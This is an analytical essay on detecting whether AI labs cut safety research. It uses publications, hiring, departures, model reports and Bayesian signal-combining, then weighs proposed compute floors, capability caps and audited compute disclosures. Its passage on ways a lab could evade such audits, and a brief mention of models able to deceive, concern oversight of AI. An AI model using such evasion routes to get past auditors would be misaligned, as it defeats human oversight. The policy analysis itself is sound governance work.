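Anthropic's decline has at least two innocent explanations. The author suggests that the people who build products such as Claude Code, its programming tool, may have started to post more. The count also seems to have left out Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, which carries many safety posts that never appear on the main research page. Because labs keep most of their best capability research secret, a share of publications can't show how a lab divides its research effort.

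The Future of Life Institute, an independent nonprofit, assesses AI companies twice a year in its *AI Safety Index*. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) counts safety publications instead of calculating their share. It includes work that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misaligned or misused AI, and leaves out capability research, papers on hallucination and the reports that accompany new models.

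| Year | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 7 | 2 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 11 | 12 | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| 2025 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 2026, to May 31 | 8 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 0 |

Anthropic's safety output nearly tripled from 2023 to 2025, while its safety share was supposedly falling. OpenAI's safety output dropped by a quarter in 2025, although its share was supposedly rising. An outside observer would have suspected Anthropic of cutting safety research based on the share, but OpenAI based on the output count.

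OpenAI's drop from 12 to 9 could easily be chance. If a lab averages 12 safety papers a year and they appear at random, it will publish nine or fewer in about one year in four. An outsider who raised an alarm only at six or fewer papers would raise a false one in about 5 percent of years without a cut, but would miss a real halving of output four times in ten. Counts for a single team are less reliable, because a team that averages three papers a year has a 5 percent chance of publishing none in a given year.

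DeepMind's count fell two years in a row, from 13 to 11 to 9, but in the first five months of 2026 it was on pace for about 17. The earlier decline might have looked like a gradual cut. Some of the change may also come from different judgments about what to include, because Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the tracking site AI Lab Watch, compiled the list up to July 2025 and the institute's staff extended it.

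A lab can also change what it publishes without changing what it funds. OpenAI told the institute that it had started an Alignment Blog in December to share work in progress sooner, which will produce more posts from the same amount of research. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* reports, based on safety researchers its author knows, that getting resources or permission to publish has been relatively hard at DeepMind. A lack of resources and a lack of permission are very different problems, but both would lower a publication count.

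The delay between a cut and its effect on publications is the biggest problem for anyone hoping for early warning. Superalignment published its best-known paper in December 2023, when, according to most of Kahn's sources, its access to chips was already getting worse.

### Job postings

A job posting shows that a lab wanted to hire someone when it posted the advertisement. Outsiders can save copies of a lab's careers page every week or month and track how many openings mention safety, and for which teams. Tracking postings is faster than waiting for papers, but the changes are hard to interpret. An advertisement may disappear because somebody took the job or because an executive withdrew the position. The invented team lost three unfilled positions in June, which would have looked much like three successful hires from outside.

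A job posting can also mislead people about which team a lab has cut. TechCrunch's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* quoted a posting for OpenAI's Alignment team, which develops ways to make AI "robustly follow human intent." A short summary circulated with the article attributed this work to the Mission Alignment team that OpenAI had just closed. A reader would have concluded that OpenAI had shut down its technical alignment research, but OpenAI still listed an Alignment group, led by Mia Glaese, in its answers to the institute's survey, which went out two months later.

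### Staff counts

Journalists and researchers estimate safety staff from organization charts, professional profiles, author lists and conversations with employees. In a March Bloomberg opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) gave a "rough estimate" of how many people focus on making AI safe. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary on a curated news site, she counted about 373 people working full-time on safety among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent.

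Neither the public part of the column nor the summary explains how she counted, and Mentat notes that it isn't clear what qualifies as a safety role. Alignment researchers, people who attack models to find flaws, content moderators and policy staff do different jobs. The average also hides large differences between companies. The summary puts OpenAI's safety staff at roughly 200 and xAI's at two or three.

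If those two figures were part of the 373, Anthropic and DeepMind together would have had only about 170 safety staff. Yet by the institute's count, those two labs have released about three times as many safety publications as OpenAI since 2023. OpenAI's 200 may include many people who work on product safeguards, or OpenAI may publish less of its work. The figures are too uncertain for differences between labs to mean much.

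A change in the share of one lab's staff who work on safety would be more informative if someone counted the same way each time, but the share can still fall without a cut. OpenAI was reportedly planning to nearly double its workforce in 2026. A safety team that stayed at 200 people would fall from 4.4 percent of a company of 4,500 to 2.2 percent of a company of 9,000, though it might also face much more competition for chips.

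The institute asked nine companies directly for the name, mission and approximate number of technical staff of each safety team. Five returned the survey, and only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a headcount, which was "10+." OpenAI listed eight safety subteams and projects but did not say how many people worked on any of them.

### Departures

Researchers often announce their departures on social media, so outsiders can spot them quickly. But a departure may have nothing to do with the lab's support for the researcher's work. People also leave for more money, to start companies, or because they are tired.

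An outsider needs to know the normal turnover rate to judge whether departures are unusual. If a fifth of the staff at a fast-growing company leave in an ordinary year, a safety group of 30 would lose about six people a year, and would lose 14 or more only about once in a thousand years. A former researcher estimated that OpenAI's AGI safety staff had lost about 14 people by August 2024, so ordinary turnover is a poor explanation for those departures, even allowing for colleagues who follow each other out. But at that rate a team of seven would lose at least two people in about four years out of ten, so two resignations from a small team are very weak evidence of a cut.

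Executive departure rates also vary. Constantin cites a Business Insider count of 12 executives who had left OpenAI by mid-August 2026. When that many executives are leaving from all parts of a company, a safety leader's exit is less surprising.

Statements from departing staff can be more useful than the fact that they left. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that people who concentrated on AGI safety were "being increasingly marginalized" at OpenAI. His evidence included the removal of three directors focused on AGI safety after the failed attempt to fire Altman, and he said he had no access to what happened behind the scenes. For an outsider who already knew about the directors, that part of his testimony is not new evidence. First-hand reports, such as Kahn's sources describing refused requests for chips, add much more.

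### Safety reports

Labs usually publish a report, often called a system card or model card, with each major model. Comparing these reports over time shows changes in which tests a lab ran, how thoroughly it ran them and who checked the results. If a test disappears, the team behind it may have lost people or time.

Each lab decides what goes into its model reports. DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety tests and had not mentioned them in the model card summary. DeepMind saves more detail for a separate report on models it considers new flagships, so a short card doesn't necessarily mean less testing. OpenAI said that outside testers had finished their work on its model only after it had deployed the model widely among its own staff. A reader who saw the testers listed in the report could easily assume they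 had finished before that deployment.

New laws will complicate the comparison. California now requires large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, so a lab may write more about its testing while spending less on it.

### Missed promises and changed wording

A missed deadline is a fairly direct sign that work lacked resources, because the lab had said what it would do. It is also easy to verify when someone has saved the original text. The institute's reviewers compared successive versions of the labs' safety frameworks. In the first version of its framework, DeepMind wrote that it "would put on hold" development or deployment in some circumstances. In the second, it wrote that its response "may involve" doing so, and the third had no such commitment. Meta similarly replaced an instruction to stop development at its highest danger level with one to continue with mitigations.

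These changes show that the labs want more freedom, but they aren't evidence that anyone on a safety team lost chips. A lab could weaken its promise to pause while hiring more alignment researchers.

Counting missed promises also penalizes labs that make specific ones. Anthropic publishes dated goals and grades itself on them, so anyone can see that it retired an alignment goal in October 2026. A lab that publishes no goals can abandon the same work without breaking a public promise. Missed promises are therefore best compared with the same lab's earlier record, not another lab's.

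### Grades from outside reviewers

The *AI Safety Index* combines many of these signals into grades. Its summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to June 3. Seven outside experts read the evidence, graded the areas they knew best, and chose their own weights for the indicators. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the area grades.

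Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, DeepMind 2.01, Meta 1.32 and xAI 0.65 on a scale where 4.0 is an A. The lowest grades were for existential safety, the area closest to long-term alignment research, where no company scored above a D+. The reviewers thought even the top three had no explicit strategy for controlling AI more capable than people.

The grades are more useful for spotting a weak lab than a cut inside a strong one. None of the 37 indicators measures the chips or staff that a lab gives its own safety research. The institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, which makes it hard to distinguish "between poor transparency and poor strategy and implementation." xAI fell from fourth place to seventh, and reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. For the first time, it also did not return the survey. Its score would look much the same whether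 it had too few staff to fill in the form or had stopped cooperating.

### Combining the signals

Since every signal is weak by itself, the natural thing to do is combine them. Bayes' rule gives a way to do this:

odds after = odds before × P(signal if cut) / P(signal if no cut)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. A signal that is equally common with and without a cut has a ratio of 1, so it is not evidence either way.

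Suppose an outsider estimates a 20 percent chance that a lab is cutting a particular team, or odds of 1 to 4. Then the team's leader leaves, and leaders are twice as likely to leave when their team is being cut. The odds double to 1 to 2, or 33 percent. Two more independent signals of the same strength would raise the odds to 2 to 1, or 67 percent.

The starting figure of 20 percent is made up, but it isn't unreasonably high. OpenAI closed three of the five safety teams described earlier, and by mid-2026 those teams had existed for about nine years in total, or roughly one closure for every three years that a team existed.

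The hard part is judging whether the signals are independent. Suppose the lab merges two departments, and as a result the team's leader leaves, its page disappears from the website, and two researchers quit because they dislike the new manager. If the merger would have caused all three signals whether or not the lab also took away the team's chips, together they count for about as much as one, and the probability of a cut is about 33 percent instead of 67. Usually the later signals add a little. If the second and third each have a likelihood ratio of 1.2 once the merger is known, the probability is 42 percent.

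The absence of warning signs is also weak evidence against a cut. For example, if leaders leave 40 percent of the time during a cut and 20 percent of the time otherwise, a leader staying lowers a 20 percent chance of a cut to about 16 percent.

### False alarms and misses

Those same rates show how often an outsider would be wrong. Suppose labs are cutting resources for 20 of 100 safety teams. The outsider watches three independent signals, each of which appears for 40 percent of the teams losing resources and 20 percent of the others.

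| Signals needed to raise an alarm | Real cuts caught, out of 20 | False alarms, out of 80 | Chance that an alarm is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least one | 15.7 | 39.0 | 29% |
| At least two | 7.0 | 8.3 | 46% |
| All three | 1.3 | 0.6 | 67% |

An outsider who suspects a cut whenever any of the three signals appears will catch most cuts but raise far more false alarms than correct ones. Waiting for all three signals makes two in three alarms correct but misses more than nine in ten cuts.

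Many false alarms about cuts come from work that has moved into products. The research team shrinks, its publications stop, and its leader takes another job, all because its method succeeded. Before raising an alarm, an outsider should look for the work under another name, in another team's papers or in the product itself.

Outsiders are more likely to miss a cut when a lab reduces a team's compute but not its staff. Job postings, staff counts and departures all track people, so they suit research limited by staff. By the production function used earlier, a team that depends heavily on compute could lose 43 percent of its output if it lost half its chips, while its headcount and website stayed the same. Outsiders might learn about the cut a year later, from a shorter list of papers or from a researcher who left.

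Secrecy weakens the method further. Safe Superintelligence keeps its research secret, so outsiders have no normal level of publication against which to detect a fall. If other labs become equally secretive, a lack of publications won't show whether they have cut safety research.

### The Preparedness dispute as a test

The dispute over whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026 tests the method on a real case. The estimate again starts at 20 percent, and a "cut" here means any loss of resources or standing.

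By mid-July, outsiders knew that OpenAI's head of safety was leaving and that the company was merging safety into research. Stan (2026) presented these as parts of the same change in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, so they count as about one signal and bring the estimate to 33 percent. The other executive departures that summer add little evidence, because people were leaving all over the company.

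The Financial Times then reported that the team was gone. Careful newspapers sometimes get such stories wrong, but suppose the paper is five times as likely to print this one if there has been a cut as if there hasn't. That raises the estimate to 71 percent. Calcalist, The Next Web and others repeated the report, but they had the same source, so their stories shouldn't raise the estimate further. OpenAI then flatly denied disbanding the team. Companies deny true stories as well as false ones, but a specific denial is risky if staff can contradict it. If OpenAI would be half as likely to issue one after a real cut as without one, the estimate falls to 56 percent.

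The probability depends heavily on how much weight the newspaper's reporting is given. It is 43 percent with a likelihood ratio of 3 instead of 5, and 71 percent with a ratio of 10. So after a month of reporting and an official statement, a reasonable outsider could still have leaned either way.

It is hard to tell whether the team was cut, partly because a "cut" can mean a loss of staff, standing or chips. A loss of staff looks unlikely, since the team's staff apparently kept their jobs, and Constantin reported that even its former head, Dylan Scandinaro, stayed at OpenAI to study the implications of AI that improves itself. A loss of standing is fairly likely, because the work no longer has a full-time leader. There is no public evidence on whether the team lost chips.

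OpenAI's restrictions on its Astra model in August don't settle the question, because the company hasn't said who decided on them and they came too soon after the change to show how the new arrangement will work over time.

The slower signals did not reveal the reorganization. OpenAI had filled in its survey for the *AI Safety Index* before it happened, so the index, published that same July, lists Preparedness first among OpenAI's safety subteams and names the departing head of safety as their leader. Any effect on publications may not appear until 2027.

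Outsiders should be able to detect cuts sooner from safety reports. They could compare the biological and hacking tests in OpenAI's launch reports from before July with those in reports from 2027. But if the reports get thinner, it may be because OpenAI tests less, or because David Robinson, who led the writing, has left.

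## Minimum shares of compute and audited disclosure

If labs had to give safety research a minimum share of their compute and let an auditor check it, outsiders would have less need to search job postings and resignations for signs of a cut. No current law sets a minimum, and OpenAI's promise of 20 percent, which nobody outside could check, didn't protect the research. In 2026 several people proposed firmer rules, some setting a minimum for safety compute and others a cap on capability research. Either rule requires someone to decide which work counts as safety and which as capability research, and labs have a strong interest in the answer.

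### The proposed numbers

In 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his coauthors argued that safety and ethical use should get at least a third of AI R&D spending, according to Gan. Anthropic's 6 percent is less than a fifth of that. The two figures aren't quite comparable, since a budget includes salaries and "ethical use" covers more than safety research.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting nonprofit that Daniel Kokotajlo founded, has published more detailed plans. In August, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggested that the US government make labs spend, for example, at least 70 percent of their compute on serving outside customers and at least 25 percent on safety research that they publish. That would leave at most 5 percent for capability research, so the plan is closer to a halt than it first looks. The government would adjust both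 minimums based on how capable it measured the models to be.

They had worked on these ideas for less than a week and also listed alternatives. One would bar labs from using a model for AI research until at least nine months after it finished training. Another would require each lab to keep its risk of causing an existential catastrophe below a level that outside assessors would check, say 1 percent a month.

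In November, Dean and Larsen, of the same group, proposed a ceiling on capability research instead. They gave an example of how a lab might allocate its compute before and after such a ceiling.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer conversations that the lab later trains on | 2% | 1% |
| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
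| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Of the 46 points moved out of capability work, 32 go to customers and only 7 to other research. A lab could comply with the ceiling by giving all 46 to customers. So the ceiling would remove the safety teams' biggest competitor for chips without guaranteeing those teams any.

Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay by about a year the "intelligence explosion," a period of very fast progress driven by AI doing AI research. They doubt that a year would be enough and want governments to use that time to agree on something more lasting. They say they aren't very confident in any one detail of the plan.

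*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, makes the more modest proposal that labs commit now to giving safety 25 percent of their compute once their models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of ability, and more after that. GPT-6 Astra scores 169.

The 25 percent figure comes from nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20 to 30 percent of a plant's capital costs. The trigger seems to come from comparing Chernobyl, which cost about $700 billion, with the most damaging AI attack so far, which ptd puts at $3 billion to $6 billion. The gap is seven or eight doublings. If the danger doubles with every five points on the index, as ptd assumes, a model capable of a Chernobyl-sized loss would score between 203 and 208.

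ptd admits that the assumption about doubling is very rough, and there is no obvious reason why the safety share of a reactor's cost should match the share of compute that safety research can use. But labs may find it easier to accept a burden that comes later. ptd also concedes that 25 percent at that point is "obviously, not enough," since the AI Futures Project's model puts AI that outperforms top experts at about 210, only five points higher.

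### How an audited disclosure would work

Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every plan to slow AI needs a way to check what a lab does with its chips. If a lab agrees not to use its newest model for research for 60 days, an auditor can't confirm that it has complied without knowing that the lab isn't secretly running the model on any chips.

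Under the disclosure system Dean and Larsen describe, a lab would first log every job on its chips, including the chip-hours, chip type, time and person responsible. For a research job, the log would also include the code and data, plus any other jobs or AI agents it started. For customer traffic, it would record which model answered and whether the lab later trained on the conversation.

The lab would then convert the chip-hours into a common unit such as H100 equivalents. AI classifiers and staff would sort the jobs into capability research and everything else, and the lab would estimate how much of its capacity sat idle.

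The lab would publish the resulting shares, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, conversion rates and an error estimate. It would also describe about 30 projects that it had not counted as capability research, drawn at random with larger projects more likely to be picked. If a tenth of the compute not counted as capability research really went to capability work, the draw would include at least one mislabeled project about 96 percent of the time. If only 2 percent did, the chance would be 45 percent. Someone would still have to spot the mislabeling from the lab's own description.

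Dean and Larsen want labs to publish through a channel where false statements carry penalties. They would start with the framework that California's SB 53 requires and later move to financial disclosures. A chief executive who could be liable for a wrong number would probably have staff check it before publication.

Finally, an outside auditor would verify the disclosure. Lifland divides this into checking that the compute visible to the auditor follows the declared split and that the lab has no other compute. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also concludes that self-reporting can't replace external oversight. It notes that TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips, which should make it easier to count the chips a lab could have.

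Some AI companies have already agreed to outside scrutiny. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, as bank supervisors sometimes have, and the company has since begun working with evaluators. Gan notes that six AI and chip companies agreed in September, under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, to let independent auditors assess their controls. However, the accord does not set an amount of compute for safety.

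The logs may be further off. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus, which Gan quotes, that it assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload." Its 6 percent figure relied on best-effort labels.

Dean and Larsen think the basic version of their method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because labs would be under great pressure to cheat. With extra measures, they think auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, auditors could enforce a ceiling on capability work, since a lab that reported using 20 percent could be using no more than 26. But the error would be too large to protect safety research at its present size, because Anthropic's was only about 4.4 percent of all its compute. Auditors could enforce a 25 percent floor for safety research, though the true share might be as low as 19 percent.

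### Who should give up the chips

Extra compute for safety has to come from customers or from capability research, and most of these proposals would take a lot from capability research. Gan built a model to find out which choice harms customers less for the same gain in safety.

Gan's model covers one lab during an 18-month "takeoff," which begins when AI can automate coding and ends when AI outperforms the top human experts. At full speed, the lab gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. Its total compute doubles every six months.

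Safety research builds up knowledge, and knowledge reduces the danger at every later date. Gan assumes that half of the learning happens without any dedicated compute, for example because the lab studies models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share, s. Compared with the starting rate, the lab learns at a speed of

½ + ½ × √(s / 5%)

Learning therefore speeds up by about a fifth if safety's share doubles to 10 percent, and by 62 percent if it rises to 25 percent.

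A regulator can raise safety's share of compute within two limits. First, the service budget caps customers' losses at 11.5 percent of the value they would have received during the takeoff, or about two months of average service. Second, no capability milestone may slip by more than 12 months, because a longer delay might let a rival overtake the lab.

Gan assumes that the value of service also grows with the square root of compute, so customers who give up 22 percent of their chips lose only 11.5 percent of the value. If all the extra safety compute comes from customers at a constant rate, safety's share rises to 14.8 percent. The regulator does better by moving that compute to the early months.

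| Plan (capability research stays at 50%) | Safety's share | Customers' share | Modeled chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full speed | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Constant increase | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| Two stages | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52.1% |
| Twelve stages | More than a third, falling to 5% | The rest | 51.0% |

Early safety work helps more because it reduces all later danger. It also takes less away from customers, since the lab has fewer chips and weaker models at that stage.

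The figures in the last column follow from the scenario's inputs and are not estimates of real risk. Gan took the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, along with the judgment used to set how productive safety research is. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25 percent, the best plan lowers it to 14 percent. Gan also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff. In one version where the danger continues, a constant plan on the same service budget leaves the chance of catastrophe at 99 percent.

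The choice between taking compute from customers and taking it from capability research depends less on those risk figures. Slowing capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but it also delays the end of the takeoff, when the lab no longer needs chips for capability research. If customers can use all the chips this frees, they will have 95 percent of the lab's compute afterward, so they lose a lot from the delay. If they can't use any of them, they stay at 45 percent and lose little. The extra safety compute should come from customers if their share afterward would be above 63.5 percent, and from both customers and capability research if it would be below that.

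A larger service budget raises the break-even point because each additional chip taken from customers hurts them more. Once the budget passes about 30 percent, capability research becomes the less harmful source of chips, even if customers could use every freed chip.

The answer also depends on what share of its compute a lab devotes to capability research. In Gan's model, if that share is above 64 percent, capability research should give up the compute, however much customers could use later. (This threshold is a different quantity from the 63.5 percent.) Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73 percent of its compute spending was not for paying customers, so Gan concludes that Anthropic's capability research should give up the compute. But the 73 percent includes free users and internal use, so the share for capability research may be below 64 percent.

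Anthropic's figures support the same conclusion. The company spent $5.56 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, so raising safety research from 4.4 to 25 percent of that spending would have cost about $1.1 billion. Paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of compute spending in the first half of the year, or about $1.5 billion for the quarter at the same rate. Taking the increase from their share would have cut their compute by roughly three quarters.

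Gan's conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the value of service grows as the square root of compute. If value levels off faster, as the fourth root, the break-even point rises to 240 percent, so the compute should always come from capability research. If value grows as compute to the power of three quarters, the break-even point falls to 43 percent, and the compute should come from customers even if they could never use more chips.

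Gan's early peak in safety compute conflicts with ptd's plan, in which the share rises as models improve. Gan's result could reverse, but only if better models more than tripled the productivity of safety research over the takeoff, which may well happen. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of the time couldn't act as coherent agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, whereas researchers can learn a great deal from today's models.

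### Telling safety research from capability research

Any minimum share of compute for safety gives labs a reason to relabel capability research as safety research. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) suggest a definition of capability research meant to work even when labs adjust or reframe their work to avoid it. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss real capability research, and they exclude anything that uses little compute.

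The simplest rule would be to count everything a lab does as capability work. Westover and Sheffield don't propose this because they want labs to be able to use the rest of their compute for safety and outside customers. But if the boundary between safety and capability work proved too hard to judge, they would consider ending the exemption for narrow safety work. Safety experiments would then count toward the same ceiling as training runs, and safety teams would again compete with capability researchers, but for a smaller pool of compute.

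Under the 25 percent floor proposed by Lifland and colleagues, auditors would check only that the lab published all the code and results from that compute, with limited exceptions. They wouldn't have to decide whether the work counted as safety research. A lab would gain little by using this compute for capability research it wanted to keep secret, since rivals could copy the published results and outsiders could spot blatant abuse. The exceptions are the weak point, because labs shouldn't publish some safety work, such as tests that show how a model could help build a weapon, and a lab could most easily hide other work in that exempt category. Published capability advances would also still speed up the whole field.

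Labeling research honestly doesn't solve the problem of research that improves both safety and capability. Gan tested how much a regulator loses by fixing the shares before knowing how well safety research works. When safety work doesn't advance capability, the chance of catastrophe is at most 0.28 percentage points higher than necessary. When it does, the gap can reach 5.9 points with the 11.5 percent budget if customers can use the freed chips. In that case the regulator has required too little safety work, because the overlap reduces what customers give up for it and the lab could have done more.

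Dean and Larsen do the opposite and count all research that serves both safety and capabilities as capability research. They think the world is short of time, so they see a drawback in safety projects that also speed up AI. In the model, faster progress is a gain for the regulator as long as the danger falls, so Gan has less reason to object. Disagreements about whether to count mixed research as safety research often come from disagreements about whether AI is moving too fast.

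Dean and Larsen list seven ways to attack their own scheme. They worry most about misclassified work and compute outside the lab. As an example of the second, Lifland describes a lab that uses another company's public model for its own AI research, which the other company would log as service to a customer. That is a large gap in a plan that moves half or more of all compute to customers. Executives might also deceive the auditor, or staff might run projects their leaders don't know about. Dean and Larsen recommend that labs state explicitly in each disclosure that they aren't misclassifying work or using outside compute to get around the rules.

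### Whether labs could use the extra compute

A lab can meet a minimum share of compute by wasting chips. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, so a 25 percent minimum would have given safety about 425,000. With Olson's rough count of 200 safety staff, that is more than 2,000 chips per person. Even the Superalignment team, which was designed to use a lot of compute, would have had about 200 per person on the weakest reading of OpenAI's pledge.

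AI agents could use much of that compute, and a lab that knew the minimum was coming would have time to hire and plan. But people still have to choose the questions and check the agents' answers. Auditors who check only that results are public would accept uninformative experiments, even if they used 400,000 chips. Unless the rule defined safety research narrowly, a lab could also fill the quota with work its products need anyway, such as monitoring its own agents. Executives would still choose the safety agendas, so a team like Superalignment could lose its chips to a team that builds filters.

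If safety research is limited by people and ideas, extra time may help more than extra chips. Amodei (2026) favors rules that slow capability research without fixing any shares of compute. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* sets out five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Labs would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days at first before using a much stronger model to develop its successors. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait.

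Lifland modeled the effects in a reply to Amodei, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). A wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay AI that matches the best human AI researchers by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These are medians of very wide ranges, and the AI Futures Project also produced the one-year estimate for the cap it prefers. Still, if the figures are roughly right, the longer wait would give safety researchers a few extra months without anyone having to decide what counts as safety research.

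### Rivals that don't comply

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) wrote that every company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. How much this matters for a safety floor depends on where the chips for it come from. If they come from the chips that serve customers, as in the table of Gan's plans, capability research keeps its half and every milestone arrives on time. The lab loses revenue, though, which might leave it with fewer chips later. Gan leaves out this effect by assuming that total compute grows at the same rate either way.

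A ceiling on capability research puts a lab at a disadvantage against any rival that ignores it. If the rival is in the same country, the government can impose the ceiling on both labs. Amodei says some forms of coordination between labs are legally difficult without government support.

China is the harder case. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States can slow down without falling behind because it has about nine times as much AI compute. If American labs cut capability research to 20 percent of their compute while Chinese developers spent 64 percent of theirs, the United States would still have 2.8 times as much compute in capability research. But Parrack also considers the possibility that China pools its compute and the United States can't. If five American labs split their country's compute evenly, each would have only a little over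 half as much for capability research as the Chinese effort, assuming the same percentages.

Lifland and colleagues add that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distill and less advanced methods to steal. This helps for a while, but Lifland thinks getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. That is far longer than the American lead, so it would probably also take an agreement with China.

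A single lab could also try slowing down on its own. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that one company stop its capability research, move those staff to alignment and product work, and resume if its rivals don't follow. This would put far more people on alignment than a compute floor would, and the company could define the pause around its existing teams instead of negotiating a common definition. Irving concedes that making the pause depend on what rivals do has a weakness, because the evidence about them would be ambiguous and companies seldom act on ambiguous evidence.
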